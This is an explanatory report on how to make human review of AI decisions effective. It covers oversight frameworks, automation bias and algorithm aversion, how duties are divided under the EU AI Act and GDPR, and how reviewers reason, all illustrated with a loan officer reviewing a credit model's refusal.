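# Making human review of AI decisions effective: how to evaluate, design and run it

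## What human review of AI decisions is and what makes it effective

Human review of AI decisions means that a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's proposal before it affects somebody's life. Lenders, hospitals, employers and police forces use it for some of their systems, mainly to keep the systems' mistakes from affecting the people being assessed. Review works only if the reviewer notices the mistakes and leaves correct answers unchanged.

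Suppose a loan officer opens an application for €12,000 from a self-employed decorator. The screen shows the word "refuse" and a score of 38 out of 100. The score is low because the decorator's bank statements show three months without income. The file also contains a hospital letter that explains the gap, but the model that produced the score does not process letters. The officer can let the refusal stand, offer a smaller loan or grant the full amount.

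A recommendation is an AI's proposed decision, score or ranking for one case, shown to a person who can depart from it. If a bank's AI model shows a loan officer the word "refuse", that word is the recommendation and the officer is the reviewer. If the officer grants the loan, that is an override, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The company that built and supplied the model is the developer, and the bank, which uses the model and employs the officer, is the deployer.

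Reviewing individual cases is one part of human oversight, the wider arrangement of people, tools and rules for monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that monitors EU institutions' use of personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes oversight as people actively supervising a system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. The checklist also warns that oversight is no "silver bullet". If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the EDPS treats that as a defect the organisation should fix before putting the system into use.

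### Approving, monitoring and supervising

The loan officer approves decisions one at a time, so the decision about the decorator takes effect only when the officer acts. Lawyers and engineers call this having a human "in the loop". The bank could instead let the model grant and refuse small loans by itself while an employee watches the decisions and stops any that look wrong. The employee is then "on the loop", and each decision takes effect unless the employee stops it.

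Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe both arrangements in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their account of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. At the seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg added that a monitor may check every output or only selected samples, and that some review starts only when an affected person contests a decision.

Supervising the system as a whole is another kind of work. A risk analyst at the bank studies thousands of the model's recommendations over several months and looks for patterns. If she finds a bad one, she can have the developer retrain the model. She can see, for example, that the model refuses self-employed people far more often than their repayment records justify, which the loan officer could hardly tell from one queue of files. However, she may never open the decorator's file, and so would miss the hospital letter. The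 seminar's working group on hiring made the same distinction between risks to an individual applicant and risks, such as long-term discrimination, that build up across many applicants.

### When oversight counts as effective

Regulators and researchers have long asked for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight, but they don't use the two words consistently. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when people are actively involved and improve the system's decisions instead of performing a formality, and effective when their involvement tangibly improves outcomes. Other writers treat the words as synonyms.

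*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

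To call the review effective, the bank would have to show that fewer applicants get wrong decisions, or that wrong decisions harm them less, than if the model ran without the officer. A job description that mentions oversight does not make the review effective, and neither does a log with the officer's initials beside every refusal.

Gaube and colleagues divide the arrangement into two layers. The task layer consists of the lending decision, the model, the staff who use it and the bank's lending rules. The oversight layer includes the people who watch for risks, any dashboards or warning tools they have, and the time and authority the organisation gives them. Information flows from the task layer to the oversight layer, and interventions flow back. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. The loan officer, for example, both uses the model and oversees it.

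The oversight layer usually needs at least three levels. Real-time oversight acts on a single output before it does harm, as when the officer overrides the decision to refuse the decorator. Systemic oversight, which is the analyst's work, examines patterns across outputs and leads to retraining, redesign or changes in how staff use the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a compliance officer reads a run of complaints and requires the bank to correct the model.

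The framework's worked example in hiring shows how the levels depend on each other. An AI system scores recorded job interviews, but it transcribes speech badly when the audio is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager can check the audio and transcription errors for individual applicants, ignore their scores and report problems upwards. A technician watches whether scores shift for whole groups of applicants, and compliance staff judge whether the problems that reach them are matters of fairness. Only the technician and the compliance staff can stop the scoring altogether. Writing the roles down also exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

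Gaube and colleagues set out three standards for what a reviewer can be expected to achieve, in order of increasing difficulty: handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a model that cannot read a foreign tax return might pass the file to the officer without a recommendation. This happens only if someone has built a mechanism for it. The EDPS lists the belief that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people as a common false assumption, since a system can register high uncertainty and still issue an answer.

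The decorator's file calls for error detection. The model's answer is wrong, and the officer has to recognise this and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether the officer can spot it and whether the available intervention works.

Synergy is the most demanding standard, because the officer must override wrong recommendations and trust correct ones well enough that officer and model together outperform either alone. Suppose the model recommends "grant" or "refuse" in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. An officer who overrides 30 of the 50 has a catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations overridden) of 60 per cent. If the same officer also overrides 60 of the 950 correct recommendations, the bank makes 80 wrong decisions, 20 missed and 60 new, where the model alone would have made 50. A bank that counted only the 30 catches would not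 see this increase. Whether the applicants and the bank are worse off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Four conditions for the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, while *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. By its definition, a reviewer is effective only if four conditions are met. There must be an action that would avert the harm (causal power). The reviewer must know that the harm threatens and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

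An officer lacks causal power if the bank's software has an override button but a central team restores the model's answer every time the officer presses it. The officer reads the hospital letter, correctly decides to override the model and presses the button, but the decorator is still refused. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Something similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

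An officer with full authority may still lack epistemic access, which requires enough knowledge to recognise the risk and respond to it, though not perfect knowledge. The screen may show "refuse" and a score of 38 with no indication of what lowered the score, or the letter may be in a different system. The officer may not know that the model ignores letters, and so have no particular reason to open one. Having only ninety seconds per file would also limit what the officer could learn. The score itself can bias the review. Sterz and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people who have seen a high risk score notice facts that agree with it more readily than facts that do not.

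Self-control, in this account, depends largely on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues give two examples of conditions that undermine it, severe lack of sleep and work so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. An officer on the 150th file of the day, after a long run of correct recommendations, may look at the hospital letter without taking it in.

An officer may also see an error and let it stand, perhaps because the bank pays a bonus for files closed per day and each override means twenty minutes of paperwork. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but having to file a report after every override may discourage them from overriding. The EDPS adds that reviewers may fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Some reviewers may also have bad intentions. For example, a racist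 reviewer with full powers and full information could reject good applicants whom the model recommends. More often, a reviewer's roles conflict, as when one employee must both meet a lending target and guard against unfair treatment.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So a bank that denies its officers any of the three has no good grounds for blaming them when a wrong refusal goes through. Gaube and colleagues warn of a real danger that individual overseers will become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

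The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because the knowledge and power a reviewer needs differ from one setting to another. They say that finding out how particular working conditions affect each of the four will take considerable empirical research. An officer could satisfy all four and still miss a well-hidden error. The list is therefore more useful for explaining why a given review fails than for proving that it works. An organisation has to check outcomes to prove that.

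### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A reviewer can make two opposite errors. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the officer confirms the refusal of the decorator's loan. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose the next applicant is a shopkeeper the officer has known for years. The model recommends refusal because she left three other loans off the form and cannot afford a fourth. The officer finds her convincing, doubts the model and grants the loan.

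The usual cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. People judge quickly from a simple cue, such as "the system is usually right", instead of checking the file. Sterz and colleagues stress that this is not stupidity, because it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system performs well. If nothing bad happens for some time, the habit becomes entrenched as what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

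The EDPS gives two examples, the first stronger than the second. In an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced readers were also affected. The second example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS considers this classic automation bias, and writes that a decision a person accepts mainly because a machine produced it is in effect automated, which some authors call "quasi-automation". But frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, because officers may often agree with a tool that is mostly right. Only their decisions in cases where the score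 was wrong could show whether they deferred to it.

Under-reliance typically comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust the system too little, or their own ability too much, may override accurate or fair outputs. A visible mistake can trigger this aversion, because trust drops after a first failure and recovers slowly. Some reviewers in badly designed jobs override outputs just to feel needed.

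Not every error comes from bias. An officer who confirms a refusal to avoid the paperwork is over-relying on the model without trusting it, so a lecture on automation bias would not help. General suspicion of the model does not help much either. An officer who becomes warier of every "refuse" will probably approve the decorator's loan, which the model wrongly refused, but will also wrongly approve the shopkeeper's.

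### The problem of watching a reliable machine

The worry that people monitor reliable machines badly is much older than current AI. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must do the basic watching, but that operators would not notice when the alarms failed, because they stop monitoring effectively once the equipment has run acceptably for a long period. Managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

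Bainbridge's more serious irony is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task because a computer can weigh more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable.

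Not all of this applies to the bank. The half-hour limit is for watching a nearly static display, whereas a loan officer gets a new file every few minutes and has to act on it. The effect of a long run of correct answers carries over much better. Whether the officer's task is impossible depends largely on whether the officer has information that the model lacks. The officer with the hospital letter can see, without recomputing the score, that it is based on an incomplete file. An officer who has only the model's data, and is less able to weigh them, is in exactly the position that Bainbridge described.

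Bainbridge had also seen the opposite failure at an automated plant, where operators working at night turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. She connected this with skill, which gives operators status and the confidence that they can take over. A monitoring job erodes that skill, since knowledge that people rarely use becomes hard to recall and develops only through practice with feedback. She suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so they might need the greatest investment in training. Forty-three years later, Gaube and colleagues still count this among the open problems of oversight, because more capable AI gives people less opportunity and incentive to maintain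 the expertise needed to review it.

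## Dividing the duties between developer and deploying organisation

The developer of the bank's loan model knows that the model does not process letters, and the bank knows that its officers have ninety seconds for each file. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they mean that an officer will probably miss the decorator's hospital letter. Good review therefore depends on the two organisations sharing such information, as well as on what each does by itself.

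### What each party can know and change

The developer can find out where the model goes wrong, because it holds the training data and test results and may hear from several banks that use the same product. It might know, for example, that the model is less accurate for people with irregular incomes. It also builds the screen, so it decides whether the officer sees the reasons for a score, whether the letter appears beside them and how many clicks an override takes. But the developer sees little of what happens at the bank. It does not know how many files an officer handles in a day, whether managers discourage overrides or which borrowers later repaid.

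The bank controls those conditions. It can hire more officers, give them more time and put their authority to override in writing. It also learns from repayments and complaints how its decisions turned out. It usually cannot retrain the model or inspect the data behind it. Some facts are unavailable to both parties. For example, if the bank refuses the decorator a loan, nobody will learn whether the decorator would have repaid it.

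IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is an example of a developer relying on conditions it did not control. According to the EDPS, Watson recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in some cases, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients that its training had not covered well. IBM assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. IBM was best placed to know which cancers the training covered poorly, while only the hospitals could give the doctors more time.

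In Poland, the problems lay mostly with the deployer. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The screen was also poor, and advisers found it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker, but a better screen would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides. The EDPS describes both cases from other people's accounts, which are not enough to determine how much of the harm each party caused.

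A sensible division gives each party the work that only it can do, and has each hand over evidence that the other can check.

| Matter | What the developer does and hands to the deployer | What the deployer does and hands to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors | Tests the model on cases like the deployer's; supplies error rates, known weak spots and results for different groups | Reports wrong recommendations that turn up in use, with the evidence that exposed them |
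| Missing information | Lists the documents and facts that the model ignores | Lists the extra information its reviewers have, and any change in the data it feeds the model |
| Screen and controls | Builds a working override and a way to stop the system; supplies results from tests with users | Shows from its records that overrides take effect and that nobody routinely reverses them |
| Time | States how long reviewers had for each case in those tests | Reports how long its own reviewers have, and how long they take |
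| Skill and authority | Supplies training material, with examples of the model's mistakes | Supplies training records and the written rule that lets reviewers depart from the model |
| Results of review | Reports the catch rate and false override rate of its test reviewers | Reports the same two figures for its own staff |
| Changes | Announces updates and repeats the tests after them | Announces changes in its applicants, products or staffing, and reports incidents |

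The row on time is easy to neglect. If the developer's test reviewers had ten minutes for each application and the bank's officers have ninety seconds, the reviewers' catch rate is a very poor guide to how often the officers will catch errors. The bank can discover the mismatch only if the developer reports how long its reviewers had and the bank measures how long its officers have.

### What the EU AI Act asks of each

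The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its detailed oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Human involvement does not affect this classification because it does not change a system's purpose or area of use, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. A bank's credit model would therefore stay in the high-risk category even if the bank added a loan officer.

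The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The developer can build measures into the product, such as an override button, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on large refusals, or do both.

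The developer must also supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

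The item on automation bias requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. The Act sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong output, so a developer could argue that a clear warning in the manual is enough. But an officer who has read the warning still does not know which of today's forty refusals is wrong. To find out, the officer needs information about the case or the model's weaknesses, which the other items on the list come closer to providing.

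Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). If a camera system in a railway station matches a passer-by to a photograph on a watchlist, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

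A second check adds little if the second person trusts the first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person sees and reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither person knows what the other decided. It considers parallel checks less open to bias from the first judgement. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests parallel checking, but the article does not specify an order. The Act does not require a second reviewer for loan decisions, so applicants get one only if the developer or the bank chooses to add one.

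The developer passes on its knowledge of the system to the bank through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The list also covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A developer who knows that the model ignores letters would have to disclose this as a performance limitation. Results for specific groups of people are required only "when appropriate", so the developer has some discretion to leave them out. Nothing on the list expressly requires the developer to report how well reviewers caught the model's errors, so a bank that wants this figure will have to ask for it in the contract.

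The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must use the model according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the model's purpose. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it has reason to think the model presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Banks that comply with the governance rules in financial services law automatically satisfy the duty to monitor.

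"Necessary support" could cover reasonable time for each file, but Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the measures the developer has indicated. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that this proves they have met the duty. But a chart does not show whether the loan officer has ever overridden the model, or what happened afterwards.

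Developers must also tell deployers more than deployers must tell them. Article 13 gives a long list of what the developer must tell the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to report risks and serious incidents, and otherwise to inform the developer "where relevant". The bank's ordinary overrides may fall outside these duties, although each one is a possible error report that an experienced officer has already written. A developer that never receives them will continue to rely on its own test results.

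In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) examined whether the Act's oversight rules can make AI decisions fairer. They identify three hopes people have for oversight: that a person will correct bias, that somebody will be accountable, and that a person will bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these hopes, for reasons that include how it splits duties between developer and deployer and its lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. Their article analyses the legal text and was written before the oversight rules apply to anyone, so it identifies gaps but doesn't show that they have caused harm.

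### When the rules apply and what guidance exists

Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all three articles, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

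If a developer first placed a system on the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date of the first unit counts for the whole type and model, so a bank could buy an unchanged loan model in 2028 and remain outside Articles 13, 14 and 26. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Omnibus also softened the duty on "AI literacy". Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

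No harmonised standard on human oversight is in place yet. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. On 7 August 2026, the German standards institute (DIN) published the English version of a draft, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and invited comments until 7 October. Part 3 deals with human oversight. The draft sets out terms, requirements and guidance for any sector. According to DIN, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a bank looking for guidance on caseloads may find less in it than a developer looking for guidance on controls.

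The European Commission has not filled the gap either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address only whether a system is high-risk. They appeared on 19 May 2026, after a February deadline had passed, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission intends to issue other guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of developers and deployers. Until it does, there is no official answer on whether a warning in a manual satisfies Article 14, or whether ninety seconds counts as necessary support.

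### When a score counts as the decision

The bank cannot wait for December 2027, because EU data protection law already restricts automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the law's examples. Organisations may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

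Under the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), a decision can still be "solely" automated even if an officer at the bank clicks a button to approve it. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. On this view, if an officer confirms every refusal without reading it, the bank is in the same legal position as if it had no officer.

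The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this point to the company that produces the score in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, calling them a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

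The Court disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had produced it.

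Under the judgment, a developer that itself produces scores about named people cannot avoid Article 22 just by writing into a contract that the customer decides. Whether the customer really decides depends on what its officers do. The position differs if the developer sells software that the bank runs on its own data, because the bank then produces the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". The number of overrides alone cannot establish whether officers decide for themselves, so a bank would need records of what they looked at and of cases in which the letter or another document changed the outcome.

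California has a more explicit test. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis. The loan officer who never opens the hospital letter would probably fail the second requirement. The test matters more to employers and landlords than to banks, since California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law. It also concerns what the reviewer does in each case, so a reviewer who studies every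 file but misses most of the errors would still pass.

### Why the EDPS distrusts a reviewer on paper

The EDPS's September 2025 paper on oversight has no legal force and does not claim to interpret the law, but it addresses the problem the statutes leave open, how an organisation can have a reviewer and still have no effective review. Where reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were operating alone. The bank would therefore ask whether the model is good enough to refuse people without an officer before asking how well the officer checks it.

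The paper also says that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. The EDPS argues that a promise of human checking can discourage proper testing, because the organisation expects its staff to catch what the tests would have found. Review also comes too late to prevent some harm. If a system wrongly picks out a person for arrest, an officer may release them after looking at the evidence, but the police have already stopped and searched them.

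The paper assigns most of the remedies to organisations. They should provide stable working conditions, enough time and training that includes examples of the system's failures, and ensure that staff can override the system without fearing for their jobs. The paper cites an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in which professionals followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. It also calls for regular external audits of both the reviewers and the software. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask how independent the officers' judgement is.

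The EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would build distrust into the institution instead of assuming that overseers are capable and well-meaning. An organisation would have to justify using the system at all, rotate its overseers, involve several people in the decisions, give each overseeing body a narrow remit, answer to the courts and be transparent, which includes publishing the results of empirical tests of how well the oversight works. Publishing these results is a much heavier demand than anything in Article 13, and it would let the bank's applicants see the overseers' catch rate.

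### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the assumption that people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the research does not support. If reviewers cannot do this, the requirement gives little protection but still gives reassurance, and officials can use it to justify adopting a faulty or controversial system that they might otherwise have had to reject. When the system then causes harm, responsibility shifts from the agency that chose it and the company that built it to the employee who was supposed to prevent the harm.

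Australia's Robodebt scheme fits part of this account. From 2016 to 2019 the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume. The case supports Green's claim that review that exists only on paper may protect nobody, but it does not show that the prospect of review persuaded the government to adopt the scheme. Evidence of officials' reasons would have to come from procurement files, ministers' statements or impact assessments, not from psychological experiments.

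Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages, without removing people and leaving the algorithms to run alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. A private bank could easily apply the first stage, since it can test its officers before it starts using the model. The second stage suits a welfare office better, because a bank's customers do not elect its managers.

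The usual reply is that no test removes every error, and a reviewer can catch some of the rest. Article 14 is based on the same assumption, since it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. Corrêa and colleagues accept that reviewers over-rely on systems and lack time and knowledge, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. If the officer who caught 30 of the loan model's 50 errors in 1,000 cases had overturned only 10 correct recommendations instead of 60, review would have reduced the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 30.

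Both sides could accept those figures and still disagree, because they compare review with different alternatives. The reply compares the officers and the model together with the model alone. Green first asks whether the institution should use the model at all, so he would also want to know how the officers did before they had it. If they made 25 mistakes in the same 1,000 cases, review has reduced the harm the model does, but the bank has still made its decisions worse by buying the model.

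To show that review works in a particular case, a defender would have to compare officers alone, the model alone and the two together. The test would have to use the bank's own staff at their normal pace, rather than volunteers with unlimited time, and count the correct answers that officers overturn as well as the errors they catch. Green's side would have to show that reviewers still fail when they have time, authority and the right information, since failure under bad conditions may only be a reason to improve those conditions. It would also need examples of institutions that adopted a poor system because somebody had promised to oversee it. Green would keep the system out of use until the institution has produced its evidence, but Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not expressly require the developer or the bank to compare officers and model in this way at any point.

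## How reviewers reason when an AI gives them a recommendation

A loan officer with enough time, the right documents and the authority to override the AI's recommendation still has to decide how closely to check each file. Much of the psychological research on that choice predates current AI. It usually starts from dual-process theory, the idea that people make judgements in two ways, one fast and one slow.

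### Two routes through one file

People reason heuristically when they judge quickly from simple cues, and analytically when they examine the evidence in a case slowly and with effort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised these as System 1 and System 2. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises an influential account by the psychologist Jonathan Evans, in which people reason heuristically by default and start to reason analytically only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

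On the heuristic route, the officer opens the decorator's file and sees "refuse" and a score of 38. The score is low, the last thirty refusals looked right, and the first bank statement shows a month without income, so the officer confirms the refusal within fifteen seconds. The officer has looked at only enough evidence to see that it fits the recommendation.

An officer who reasons analytically notices that the decorator earned steadily for four years before the three months without income. That is an odd pattern for someone who cannot find work, so the officer looks for an explanation and opens the hospital letter. The officer compares the letter's dates with the gap and checks whether the income came back afterwards before deciding whether the refusal makes sense.

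Heuristics can also lead a reviewer to reject a recommendation quickly, as when the officer trusts the familiar shopkeeper and grants her loan without opening her credit record. When the recommendation conflicts with the officer's own impression, the officer may therefore follow the impression without checking.

### Cues that settle the matter early

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgement. An officer who would have given the decorator 60 out of 100 unaided might see the 38, adjust upwards for the four good years and stop at 48. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted an algorithm's advice more often if they received it before forming their own view. Anchoring would explain that, but so would the simpler fact that people without a view have nothing to weigh against the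 advice.

Fluent wording may have a similar effect. An officer who sees only "38" has to work out what is wrong with the application, but one who sees "sustained loss of income, insufficient capacity to repay" can copy that reason straight into the log. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. They did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so their experiments can't show how much the wording contributes.

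A good record is a better reason to accept a recommendation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was right most of the time, but not always. After talking to the model, participants raised the probability they gave to its answer from about 53 to 81 per cent on average. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so a large rise was reasonable. But a good record supports every recommendation equally, including the wrong ones.

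Reviewers with a heavy workload have less attention for anything beyond these cues. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found more automation bias when people had more to keep in mind.

### Objections to two separate systems

Many psychologists doubt that the mind divides so neatly into fast and slow thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticises two assumptions. The first is exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can reach certain answers. De Neys finds no solid evidence for it. The second concerns what makes a person switch from intuition to deliberation. De Neys argues that the leading accounts of this switch fail because they presuppose exclusivity. If fast thinking could never suggest that the decorator deserves the loan, it is hard to see what would make a fast-thinking officer uneasy about the refusal.

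Some of the evidence comes from two-response experiments, in which participants must give a first answer very quickly and then have plenty of time to reconsider, as Dewey explains in a commentary on De Neys. If only deliberation could produce correct answers to tricky problems, nearly all the first answers would be wrong. De Neys argues that the results contradict this. Similarly, an officer who has seen many gaps caused by illness might sense within seconds that the refusal is a mistake.

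Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether deliberation uses a different mechanism from intuition. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two shares, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy appeared on the screen. One group was told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. In both groups, the same model best accounted for most people's choices, decision times and confidence. In this model, the pieces of evidence all influence one another at the same time until one option and the evidence for it form a coherent picture. The reflective group did not shift towards working through rules step by step, but its choices came closer to a statistical ideal.

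The experiment had all the evidence in one small table, so its results are more informative about how people combine facts in front of them than about whether they would open a letter in another window, which is often what matters in a review.

In practice, "heuristic" and "analytical" can describe how much evidence a reviewer examines before deciding. The amount is a matter of degree, and an organisation can influence it without knowing how many systems the mind has. Dual-process theory no longer supports the assumption that quick decisions are wrong or that slow ones are right.

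### When a check is worth the effort

If checking is a matter of degree, it helps to ask what a reviewer gains from doing more of it. On a simple cost-benefit account, a reviewer checks when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the effort. The chance of finding an error has two parts, because the recommendation must be wrong and the check must reveal it:

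chance of an error × chance that a check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the loan model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a proper check reveals half of the errors, and each wrong decision costs €600. A proper check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × €600 = €15, so it is worth doing if it takes €10 of the officer's time.

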